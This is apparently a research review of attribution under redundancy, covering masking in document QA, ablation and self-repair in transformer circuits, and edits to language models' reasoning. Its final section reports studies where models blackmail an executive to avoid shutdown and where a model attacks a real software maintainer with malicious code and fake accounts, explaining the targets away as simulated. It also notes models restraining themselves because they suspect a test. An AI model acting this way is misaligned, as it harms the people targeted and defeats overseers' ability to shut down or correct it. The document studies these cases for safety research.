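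The language model Claude annotated the questions, and two people independently checked 60 of them from this benchmark and a second one. They confirmed all 15 of the copies they checked in the first benchmark, but found copies in 2 of the 15 questions that Claude had marked as having none. Given these misses, the true share may be nearer a third, but 15 questions are too few for a precise estimate.

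### Masking one copy or all of them

To measure how copies affect removal tests, Yuan and colleagues selected 56 facts with a copy on another page and 98 controls that seemed to appear only in the marked place. They gave each model six pages, including the marked page and any page with a copy, and covered text with grey boxes. In one condition they covered only the marked instances, in another every known instance, and in a third random lines of the same total area.

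Three of the models took images of the pages as input, and the fourth took the pages' text. For each model, the table covers the questions with copies that the model answered correctly before any masking. The last column also includes the controls.

| Model | Answers | Survive masking of the marked source | Survive masking of every instance | Survive the first but fail under the second | Changed by random masks |
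|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% | 55% | 3.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% | 46% | 7.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% | 41% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-4B (text) | 25 | 76% | 20% | 56% | 10.1% |

For 41% to 56% of these answers, a tester who masked only the marked source would have missed that the answer depends on the fact. The samples are small, and the 95% interval for GPT-6.1 Sol runs from 23% to 59%, but in every model the effect is much larger than that of random masks. Masking only the copies also had little effect. The text model kept 76% of its answers when the masks covered only the marked source or only the copies, and 20% when they covered both, much as expected from the OR table.

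Before running the experiment, Yuan and colleagues set a criterion for whether the masks worked. Of the control questions a model couldn't answer without the document, it should still answer no more than 20% after the only known source was masked. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the text model passed, with 14% and 12%. InternVL3-8B narrowly failed with 20.4%, and GPT-6.1 Sol failed with 28.4%, so by this criterion the masking isn't validated for those two models.

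They then read every surviving control. In 8 of InternVL3-8B's 11 cases and 14 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 19, the fact was still in the six pages, for instance in a picture or as a value the model could calculate from other numbers. In the other five GPT-6.1 Sol cases, the only explanation they found was that the model remembered the published source. Without the controls whose facts were still visible, the rates fall to 6.5% and 9.4%. Excluding those controls afterwards is weaker evidence than passing the original test. However, an overlooked copy lets an answer survive both masks, which makes the measured effect smaller, so the failed checks make an exaggerated effect unlikely. They also show how hard it is to list every copy of a fact, even in six pages.

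In this experiment, every question with copies had a copy in the model's input, so the percentages don't apply to documents in general. If 19.5% of questions have a copy and a single mask misses 41% to 56% of those, the mask misses about 8% to 11% of all questions. The figure would be lower for systems that fetch only some pages. A keyword search that chose five pages returned both the marked page and a copy for half of the questions that had a copy on another page.

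### When a joint loss indicates redundancy

In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) removed passages from the material that language models used to answer questions. Answering each question required facts from more than one passage. Removing two supporting passages together reduced performance far more than removing either alone.

To show redundancy, the loss from removing both passages must exceed the sum of the separate losses, not just each of them. Suppose half of the questions need only the first passage and half need only the second. Removing either passage then loses half of the answers and removing both loses all of them, although the passages aren't redundant for any question. Jain and Vedam describe the effect as non-additive, which would be surprising if every question strictly needed both passages, since removing one would then cause the entire loss. Some models may have been able to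 answer from one passage by guessing or remembering the rest.

Adding a copy is a gentler test than removing one. When Jain and Vedam duplicated a passage, the answers mostly stayed the same, but the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy changed. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026) used invented events so that models couldn't answer from memory. Giving a model up to five exact or paraphrased copies of a document didn't significantly improve its answers, but giving it different kinds of documents that supported the same answer, such as a news story and a blog post, improved accuracy by 17% to 47%.

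A model may understand one document and misread another that supports the same answer, so one can't always replace the other. Like the news story and the blog post, a chart and a sentence that repeats one of its values are not exact duplicates. Covering the chart may leave a strong model's answer unchanged but make a model that reads the sentence badly answer worse.

### Three questions about a source

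Yuan and colleagues distinguish three questions that testers often confuse:

- Is this region necessary? Masking the region and leaving everything else in place answers this.
- Does the answer depend on the fact? Masking every instance of the fact answers this.
- Which instance did the model read? Masking can't answer this.

If the same number appears on pages 7 and 34 of a document, the model may have read it on either page or on both. Masking pages can give the same results in all three cases.

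The third question matters when a model cites its sources. If a model cites page 34, that page may support the answer even though the model took the answer from page 7. A tester could change the number on page 34 and see which number the model gives. That would show which page the model follows when the two disagree, but the model might use the pages differently when they agree.

Confusing the first two questions can lead a system to withhold correct answers. EVICT, a method for deciding when a model should decline to answer, masks the region the model cites and withholds the answer if masking doesn't change it. Yuan and colleagues simulated the method with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, treating the marked source as the cited region. EVICT would have withheld 86% of the correct answers whose facts had a copy, compared with 16% for the controls. When they asked the model to point to its own sources, only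 18% of its usable answers overlapped any instance of the fact, so they draw no conclusion about how the method performs in practice.

### Searching for copies automatically

Masking every instance of a cue requires a list of those instances, which benchmarks don't provide. *Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data with RAG Systems* (2024) offers an early solution for text. The method groups similar pieces of evidence, removes each group together, and scores the group by how much the answer changes.

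Yuan and colleagues built a search for documents that mix text, charts and tables:

1. A model that reads images looks at the marked source and writes down the fact it provides, along with key strings such as numbers and names.
2. The program collects other blocks of text from pages that contain a key string or that rank highly in a keyword search.
3. The same model looks at each block and judges whether it establishes the same fact without help.
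4. The program masks the marked source and every block that the model accepted.

The search found 55% of the pages with copies, short of the 70% target Yuan and colleagues had set, and 68% of the pages it accepted did contain a copy. In the masking experiment, 86% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers survived when only the marked source was masked, 38% survived the automatic masks, and 24% survived when the masks covered every block with an annotated instance. In each of the three models tested, the automatic masks closed about 78% of the gap between masking only the source and masking every annotated block. An incomplete list was enough because only copies on the six pages mattered.

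Masking more text might have caused the drop by itself, so Yuan and colleagues also masked the marked source plus unrelated blocks of the same extra area. Survival changed by less than five percentage points.

A simpler rule, masking every block that contains a key string, removed the answers at least as well. But a string like "41%" can occur many times with different meanings, and this rule masked three times as much area as the checked search. It also changed whether the model was right on 9.5% of the controls, compared with 3.3% for the search. The simpler rule is good enough to test whether an answer survives, but the extra masking makes a changed answer harder to interpret.

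### Shared credit and missing questions

Some methods score every part of a document instead of masking one chosen region. ContextCite removes random halves of the text many times and fits a linear model, which gives each part a weight for its effect on the answer. The method can detect redundant sources because the random removals sometimes take out every copy of a cue, but it divides the weight among them.

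If any one of k copies is enough, a copy makes a difference only when the other k − 1 are missing. When each block is present half of the time, a copy's average effect on whether the answer is right is 1/2^(k−1). With two copies, each gets 1/2, the same as its Shapley value. With four copies, each gets 1/8, compared with a Shapley value of 1/4, and the four effects add up to 1/2 instead of 1.

Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite with 128 random removals per question on the text model's correct answers. The marked block scored 10.1 on average when its fact had a copy and 32.8 when it didn't. All the instances together scored 30.6, so they split roughly the credit that a single source would get. With a copy, the marked block's average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0, so a user who looked only at the top few blocks could easily miss it. The rankings changed considerably between 64 and 128 removals,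 so the averages are more reliable than the scores for any one question.

Testers may not notice these problems if their benchmark contains few questions with copies. To build DocAttriBench, a benchmark for locating the source of an answer, its creators masked each element of a single page in turn and kept the one whose removal made the correct answer least likely. They also filtered out ambiguous cases, including facts repeated on the page. Among 145 questions that Yuan and colleagues had annotated, 78 of the 115 without a copy (68%) remained in the benchmark, but only 11 of the 30 with one (37%) did.

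Yuan and colleagues didn't have the filtering records, so they can't be sure that the filter caused the difference. That explanation is consistent with another pattern, though: facts with copies elsewhere in the document were also more likely to appear twice on the marked page. If the filter is responsible, a method that masks one region at a time will look more reliable on this benchmark than on ordinary documents, because the filter removed many of the questions the method fails on.

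## Switching off components inside a network

Covering a number in a document changes only the model's input. To find out which parts of a network produce an answer, researchers edit the network itself while it runs. In an ablation, they switch off a component or replace its activity with something uninformative, and see whether the output changes.

Ablation has the same weakness as a single-cue edit. If another component can do the same job, the output may stay the same even though the network was using the ablated one. Ablation may also change how later components behave, whereas deleting a sentence from a document leaves the other sentences unchanged.

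### Direct and total effects

Most of this research concerns transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or part of a word). In each layer, attention heads copy information from other tokens, usually earlier ones, and a small network called an MLP processes the information at each token. The heads and MLPs add their outputs to the residual stream, and the model converts the final total into logits for the next token.

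Because the outputs add up, researchers can calculate a head's direct effect, which is how much the head itself contributes to the logit of the right answer. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers ablate the head and let every later component recalculate. In Hall's terms, the direct effect is closer to production and the total effect is closer to dependence.

A component's direct and total effects can differ in either direction. A head that only passes information to later heads has no direct effect but may have a large total effect. A total effect smaller than the direct effect is a sign of self-repair, in which later components make up for an ablation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5. If ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other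 0.3.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Researchers first noticed this while studying how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that the logit of the right name, "Mary", exceeded the logit of "John" by an average of 3.56.

They searched the model's 144 heads for ones with a large direct effect on this difference and found three that attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. They called these name movers. To check whether they had missed any, they ablated all three at once, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing other names. This preserves the information that the head is passing on a name but removes which name it is.

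The logit difference fell by only 5%. When Wang and colleagues measured direct effects again, other heads had taken over the copying. The team called the eight strongest backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers. Of the other four, two attended equally to both names and two favoured "John".

Redundancy made it hard to tell when an explanation of the network was complete. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough for the task. An explanation that includes only one of them will still perform the task when run alone. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed removing the same components from the explanation and the full model, then comparing the results. If the model can still perform the task but the explanation can't, the explanation is missing something.

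Their own explanation, which had 26 heads including eight backups, passed when they removed random groups of heads or all the heads of one type. But a greedy search found groups whose removal left the explanation's logit difference up to 3.09 away from the model's, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the explanation was still incomplete even with the backups.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated whole layers of attention heads by replacing their activity with activity from other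 prompts.

In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer also deprives later layers of information. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

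Some of the compensation came from late MLPs, which often lower the logit of the model's leading answer. They lowered it less when an attention layer supporting that answer was missing. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

McGrath and colleagues say that this disproves the guess about dropout. It shows that self-repair can arise without dropout, but dropout may still have encouraged it in GPT-2. They conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components, so that a network with backups learns better.

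### Self-repair without a backup

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in ordinary text rather than on a single task, and ablated individual heads rather than whole layers. They found it in many later layers of models from several families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. The amount varied greatly across heads and tokens. Repair was incomplete on average, but on some tokens it overcompensated for the ablation and raised the correct token's logit.

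They identified two mechanisms, and neither needs a spare component that takes over the work. One is LayerNorm, a step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before the model calculates the logits. Ablating a head usually makes the residual stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which magnifies everything that remains. If no other component responds, the change in the right answer's logit is

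(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect,

where S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The rest of the calculation gains 0.02 × 15 = 0.30, while the loss of the head costs 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51. The logit therefore falls by only 0.21, although no component has changed what it does.

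By a rough estimate, LayerNorm made up for 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. This amount depends on the kind of ablation. For one head in a small Pythia model, LayerNorm's divisor shrank on 91% of the tested tokens when Rushing and Nanda replaced the head's output with activity from other text, and on all of them when they set the output to zero.

The other mechanism involves neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. A few neurons often account for much of the effect. In Llama-7B, whose layers each have 11,008 neurons, the most active one compensated for at least 10% of a particular head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. The neurons responsible vary from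 prompt to prompt.

The ablation result is accurate in this example, because the head raises the logit by only 0.3 once the neuron has responded. A gap between direct and total effects therefore doesn't by itself show that a network has a backup.

GPT-2's backup name movers are a better candidate for preemption. When Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began copying names too. This fits the idea that several heads can do a task, and that the earliest one leaves a signal that the task is done. If so, the name movers preempt the backups. But Rushing and Nanda have the impression that some basic kinds of heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, have no backups.

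### What ablation studies miss

Mueller argued in 2024 that redundancy makes ablation studies systematically miss causes. A layer contains many neurons, some of which are likely to have similar effects, and engineers can often remove a large part of a network without much loss of performance. If researchers ablate one component at a time and keep only those whose removal changes the output, they will probably miss many others that contribute to it.

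One possible reply is that missing a few components is acceptable when there are so many to search. Mueller answers that the omissions may not be random. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, ablation will miss those kinds more often. The other reply, described in the first section, is that partial causes in continuous networks still have measurable effects. Mueller answers that researchers usually discard small effects, but this answer is weaker because they could lower the threshold or report every effect. The objection about bias would still apply to any component whose effect is lost in the noise.

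Mueller treats preemption as the easier case, in which ablation finds the component that produced the output, and ablating that component then exposes its backup. This works only if the backup doesn't fully compensate for the ablation. McGrath and colleagues describe a toy network in which a component normally supplies the whole output, u, and a backup supplies u whenever the component doesn't. Ablating the component leaves the output at u, just as the bottle still shatters if Suzy doesn't throw. A search based only on the final output would find neither the component nor its backup.

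In GPT-2, ablating all three name mover heads reduces the logit difference by only 5%, so a researcher using a 10% threshold would reject even the whole group as unimportant. Wang and colleagues found these heads by measuring direct effects.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares the name movers and their backups on the same scale. It also repeats the comparison while holding some later components at their intact-model values, so that those components can't compensate. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition handles late preemption the same way, by holding "Billy's rock hits" at "no".

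| Heads replaced | Effect when later components can respond | Effect with later components held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Ordinary ablation ranks the backups above the heads they back up, the reverse of what Mueller expected. A score of 0.74 also means the backups weren't completely dormant, which fits the observation that half of them already behaved like name movers.

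Researchers rarely know in advance which components to hold fixed, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over many random choices of them. They also train a program to find groups of heads whose joint replacement does the most damage, starting with large groups and moving to smaller ones. In three language models, this order gave better results than training on one head at a time throughout.

### Removing the primary components first

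A researcher who knows the main components can look for their backups by removing the main ones and ablating each of the others again. *Conditional Co-Ablation* scores each head by how much its effect grows after this removal. In GPT-2, the score ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model and 50% for chance.

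The backups might have stood out merely because the model was damaged. To check this, the researchers tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in position and in how much their removal disrupted the model. After these removals, backups scored higher than other heads only about 40% of the time, so the growth in the backups' effects was specific to losing the name movers.

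In another test, they removed the name movers while holding the backup heads they had identified at their original activity. The logit difference fell sharply, whereas it had fallen by only 0.28, from 2.57, when the backups could respond. This is like the yeast experiment suggested earlier, deleting gene A while keeping gene B at its original level. The result indicates that GPT-2 relies mostly on compensation here, not on standing duplicates.

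On eight other models, the method also worked better than adding random heads. But it requires a known set of main components to remove. With simultaneous overdetermination, there may be no such set, because no component stands out when researchers ablate them one at a time. Mueller made the same point about where to begin a search.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues offer a way to search without knowing the main components. They study edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another, and sort the edges entering a component into AND gates, OR gates and sums, which they call ADDER gates.

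They show that a very small transformer can contain all three gates. Two heads each output 1, except in the ADDER gate, where the second outputs 1.5. The next step receives their sum, x. ReLU is a standard operation that replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Gate | Calculation | Neither head | One head | Both heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
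| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 0 | 1 or 1.5 | 2.5 |

To find the gates in a real model, Chen and colleagues run it on a normal prompt and a corrupted one. In the corrupted version of the sentence about Mary and John, Alice gave the drink, so the names no longer identify Mary as the recipient. The researchers then copy activity between the two runs, one edge at a time. Copying corrupted activity into the normal run is a removal test, which misses OR edges. Copying normal activity into the corrupted run is an insertion test, which misses AND edges. Both tests find ADDER edges.

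The gates also explain why two common standards for a good circuit conflict. If the circuit only has to reproduce the model's output when everything else is corrupted, it needs every AND and ADDER edge but just one edge from each OR gate. The other standard, that removing the circuit must break the model, requires every OR and ADDER edge but just one from each AND gate. A circuit can therefore score very well on the first standard while omitting most of the backups.

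Chen and colleagues tested their classification on GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges from the same receiving component, 30 times for each component. Removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, but much more for ADDER gates. Removing one edge from an OR gate had little effect, but this is weak evidence because it was partly why they had classed these edges as OR. Better evidence is that removing circuits found with both tests damaged the model more than removing circuits of the same size found with the removal test alone.

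The way the gates group components also makes sense, since OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, such as several heads that locate the repeated name, while AND gates usually joined components with different functions. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output.

The proofs assume that the receiving component connects directly to the output, which is often false in a deep network. Suppose a single edge feeds a backup head, and a name mover can produce the answer without that head. Removing the edge has no effect, while inserting it into the corrupted run restores the answer. The tests would classify the edge as part of an OR gate at the backup head, although the redundancy occurs later, where the two heads' outputs combine. Some of the OR gates that Chen and colleagues report lead into backup name movers.

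A gate can also look like an OR when its inputs merely have diminishing returns. Suppose either input alone raises the output to 0.9 and both together raise it to 1. With a threshold of 0.2, the insertion test detects both inputs and the removal test detects neither. But removing one input still lowers the output by 0.1, so the second input isn't fully redundant.

### Pairs and triplets in a model of cells

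In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) switched off combinations of features in Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of about 100 million cells. A feature is a pattern in the model's internal activity that a separate network learned to detect, and many features match a known biological process.

The redundancy ratio divides the effect of ablating several features together by the sum of their separate effects. For three features it is

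R = |d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|),

where each d is the standardized change in a later feature. An earlier study by Kendiukhov tested 20 pairs of features from the same process and found a median ratio of 0.74. The new study tested eight triplets, using all seven possible ablations on 200 cells each. For triplets from the same process, the average ratio was 0.59. Once two features were gone, ablating the third usually made little further difference.

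Kendiukhov interprets ratios below 1 as redundancy. But features that back each other up should have a ratio above 1, because ablating either one alone does little and ablating both does a lot.

| Rule | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | infinite |
| effects add up | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| both are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

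A ratio of 0.74 lies between the last two rows. As in yeast's nonessential complexes, the first ablation may cause most of the damage. Each triplet contained one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11. If the early feature feeds the later ones, ablating it also removes much of their effect.

Ratios above 1 occurred in only 7 of 5,000 measurements, which is evidence against backups among these particular features. Kendiukhov concludes from this rarity that the model has no gates requiring several features at once, but such gates would produce ratios below 1. Backups did produce a high ratio in GPT-2, where *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that ablating the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

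The fall from 0.74 to 0.59 doesn't require a three-way interaction either. If each ablation removed 52% of the signal left by the others, the ratio would be 0.74 for pairs and 0.57 for triplets.

### Removing a direction instead of a unit

Testing combinations of units is impractical when hundreds of them carry the same information. Researchers can instead remove the information from all of them at once. Networks often represent a property as a direction, which is a fixed pattern across the numbers in the residual stream. Many units can write to the same direction, and removing it from a layer's output removes all their contributions to it, so researchers don't need to identify the units first.

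Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, compared the two methods in a language model with 125 million parameters. Some of its units were built to calculate "A and B" or "A and not B", which makes them easier to interpret. One unit distinguished common function words, such as "the", from content words. Ablating it changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats. A loss of 1 nat means the right word's probability is divided by about 2.7.

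Removing the corresponding direction did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same size. For a direction that marks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228. The damage was also greater at the relevant words, so it wasn't just a general disturbance. Removing a random direction may do very little damage, so these ratios don't mean that the absolute damage was large.

Oskin concludes that researchers should ablate directions rather than units in a redundant network. Ablating a direction is a good way to find out whether a model uses a property, but it can't show how the property is distributed across units. A direction could matter because any one of several units is enough on its own, or because hundreds of units each add a little. In the second case, ablating one unit would also have almost no effect, even though no other unit duplicates its contribution.

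### Has anyone found full overdetermination?

In 2024 Mueller knew of no large language model in which several components were active together and each was fully sufficient on its own, and expected the effects of most shared causes to add up instead. Later evidence mostly supports that expectation. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models whose prior knowledge conflicts with the image they are shown. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads promote the answer from prior knowledge. Of the answers that changed when the researchers ablated all 21 heads, 85.5% didn't change when they ablated any one head alone.

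Ablating one of these heads lowered the logit margin of the prior-knowledge answer by 0.2 to 1.7, so each head made a measurable contribution, even though the heads look highly redundant when judged by answers alone. In a smaller model, PaliGemma 3B, the corresponding share was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

The name mover heads in GPT-2 aren't clear evidence of overdetermination, because their backups mostly take over in response to the ablation. The OR gates that Chen and colleagues found are closer to what Mueller described, but removing one input to such a gate could still have a small effect that falls below the threshold for detection.

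When two attention heads in a transformer write the same answer directly to the output, their contributions to its logit add up. If no other component responds, removing either head lowers the logit, apart from the effect of LayerNorm's rescaling, so the two heads can't fully overdetermine it. Full overdetermination requires a later component that receives both signals and responds no more strongly to both than to either alone, like the OR gate in the toy transformer. To find such a component, researchers could measure a candidate's activity with both signals, with each alone and with neither, while holding the rest of the network fixed.

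## Edits to the prompts and reasoning of language models

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Researchers edit both this reasoning and the prompt to work out why a model behaved badly. For example, if a model threatens an executive who plans to shut it down, researchers can delete the shutdown plan from the prompt and see whether the threats stop. If the threats continue, self-preservation may have had nothing to do with them, or the prompt may have contained a second reason to make them.

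### Two reasons for blackmail

In a 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, models working as office assistants sometimes resorted to blackmail. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) adapted the scenario in *Thought Branches*. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at a fictional consulting firm. The emails reveal that the firm will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. and install a system with different priorities, and that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. In some runs, the model threatens to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe.

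Two cues in the emails could prompt the blackmail: the threat of replacement, and the conflict between Alex's goals and the firm's new ones. Lynch and colleagues varied both in a factorial design. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that models blackmailed when they faced either cue, and did so even when the replacement shared their goals. So each cue could be enough alone, at least in some runs.

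When behaviour varies from run to run, a cue can be sufficient to a greater or lesser degree. Suppose a model blackmails in 90% of runs with both cues, 80% with either one and 5% with neither. The interaction is 90 − 80 − 80 + 5 = −65 points, so either cue largely makes up for the loss of the other. If the rates with one cue were 50% and 45%, the interaction would be zero. Each cue alone would still produce plenty of blackmail, but removing either would roughly halve the rate, so removing one cue at a time would reveal the effect of each.

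*Hofstadter-Mobius Loops* argues that an agent that cared only about its goals should be indifferent to a successor that will pursue them equally well, so blackmail when the successor shares the model's goals suggests a response to the threat against the model itself. But this inference needs a comparison with a version of the prompt that has neither a goal conflict nor a threat to the model. The same paper reports a 2025 finding by Gomez that two models made coercive threats without a goal conflict or an imminent threat to their autonomy, so something else in the prompt must have been enough for those models.

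The prompt that Macar and colleagues used contains several possible causes of blackmail. It asks Alex to consider what the situation implies for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. According to the emails, only Kyle can stop the wipe and everyone else is unreachable. The emails also give Alex the means of blackmail. A model might choose blackmail because it is the obvious way to continue the story, without any stable motive of its own. The threat is also hard to remove, because deleting the chief executive's announcement would leave mentions of the wipe in three other emails, from Kyle, the security director and a worried colleague.

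### Telling a model that its target is real

Models may also behave differently if they treat a scenario as fictional. *Hofstadter-Mobius Loops* notes that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it treated the scenario as real in its written reasoning. This is a correlation, because nobody edited the reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, later edited this kind of information directly.

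In July 2026, AISI tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In nine of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, described in AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

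During that run, the model wrote that the maintainer was simulated, so it may have attacked because it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident in a simulator without internet access. On long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the account was older than the exercise, that the maintainer was not an authorized target, and that the attack would affect real people.

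The researchers tested nine different numbers of clarifications, from none to 16, and ran the model 25 times with each. The attack rate didn't fall, and with all 16 the model continued the attack in every run. Yet when they asked the model directly about the attack, about four clarifications were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm real people.

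This null result supports only the conclusion that, in this situation, the attack didn't depend on the summary leaving open the possibility that the maintainer was simulated. It doesn't show that such information never affects the model, because many other cues favoured continuing. The model still had the task of finding the data and a general instruction not to give up if its first approach failed. The summary still recorded that the attack was under way and listed ways to continue it among the next steps. Any of these might have kept the attack going. The attack rate was also at its ceiling, where a yes-or-no measure can miss a weakened tendency to attack. At 95% confidence, 25 attacks in 25 runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 89%.

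Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary repeating that the people were real and ordering the model not to attack them. The model continued attacking in only three of 25 runs. The researchers report testing this order only in combination with the 16 clarifications, so a test of the order alone is needed to show whether it would have worked without them. If it wouldn't have, the clarifications had an effect that the earlier null result concealed.

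The clarifications may also have become less effective over time. In the runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers paused after each turn to ask Mythos 5 about the maintainer. The longer the attack went on, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence doesn't seem to explain this. Another model judged that Mythos 5's observations counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, and supported a link in only one.

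Järviniemi and colleagues interpret the behaviour as motivated reasoning. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, such as inferring that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. They think the most likely motive was to complete the task, though they say this is difficult to analyse.

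The null result fits this account, because an excuse can fail without stopping the behaviour it excuses. One excuse can also substitute for another. In a second evaluation, with 100 simulated scenarios, models that attacked often reasoned that the task permitted it, or treated a routine message to continue as authorization. But the explanation in terms of the task also has a difficulty, because the model continued even after some of the 16 clarifications indicated that the attack would not lead to the data. A more direct test of this motive would remove the list of next steps and the record of earlier attacks, with and without the clarifications.

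A model's restraint can also have redundant causes. In the second evaluation, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, and its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. But Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to recognize the exercise as a test of alignment. They might have held back because the attack was harmful, because they suspected a test, or both. Järviniemi and colleagues are therefore not confident that the improvement reflects better alignment. To be confident, they would need scenarios in which the harm is clear and nothing suggests a test.

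### Sentences that come back

Editing a model's reasoning is more complicated than editing a document because the model keeps writing after the edit and may restore the deleted idea, much as later components of a network can compensate for an ablated one.

Macar and colleagues studied this with four models, including DeepSeek-R1, in the scenario with Alex and Kyle. For each model, they collected 20 pieces of reasoning that had led to blackmail. For each sentence, they cut the reasoning off just before it and let the model continue from there 100 times. A judge model sorted the final responses into six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance of the wipe.

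Their basic measure of a sentence's importance compares the responses when the sentence S stays with those when the model writes something different in its place:

importance(S) = D_KL[p(response | a different sentence replaces S) ‖ p(response | S stays)].

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D_KL, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all responses, where p and q are a response's probabilities under the first and second distributions. It is zero if the distributions are identical. The unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit, about 0.69 nats, for base-2 logarithms. If there were only two possible responses, a rise in blackmail from 50% to 54% of runs would give about 0.003 nats, and a rise from 50% to 90% would give about 0.37.

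The basic measure misses ideas that return. If the model deletes a plan and writes it again three sentences later, the final response may stay the same although the plan was essential. Macar and colleagues therefore kept intervening whenever similar content reappeared. A sentence's resilience is the number of interventions needed before its content stays absent. The revised importance measure uses only continuations from which the content is missing altogether:

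revised importance(S) = D_KL[p(response | nothing like S appears there or later) ‖ p(response | S stays)].

All kinds of sentence looked about equally important on the basic measure, but on the revised one, sentences that formed a plan mattered more, such as a proposal to email Kyle and make clear that the affair would come out. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had the lowest resilience in all four models and usually disappeared for good after about one to four interventions. Their revised importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Whether those figures are in nats or bits, the divergence is too small for any response's probability to have changed by more than about four percentage points.

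The high score for plans is not very surprising, because a model prevented from writing anything resembling a plan to blackmail Kyle has little opportunity to blackmail him. The low score for self-preservation is more informative, because a model could easily carry out the same plan without declaring that its survival comes first.

Macar and colleagues also tested insertions by adding sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other options to reasoning that was heading towards blackmail or whistleblowing. Handwritten sentences, and sentences taken from other models or other runs, had effects close to zero on average. Sentences that the model produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour completely. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of the handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text that followed, compared with 11.4% of the model's own.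 The model often ignored a sentence that didn't fit, or soon overwrote it. When a handwritten edit doesn't change the behaviour, this may be the reason.

### Motives that stay out of the text

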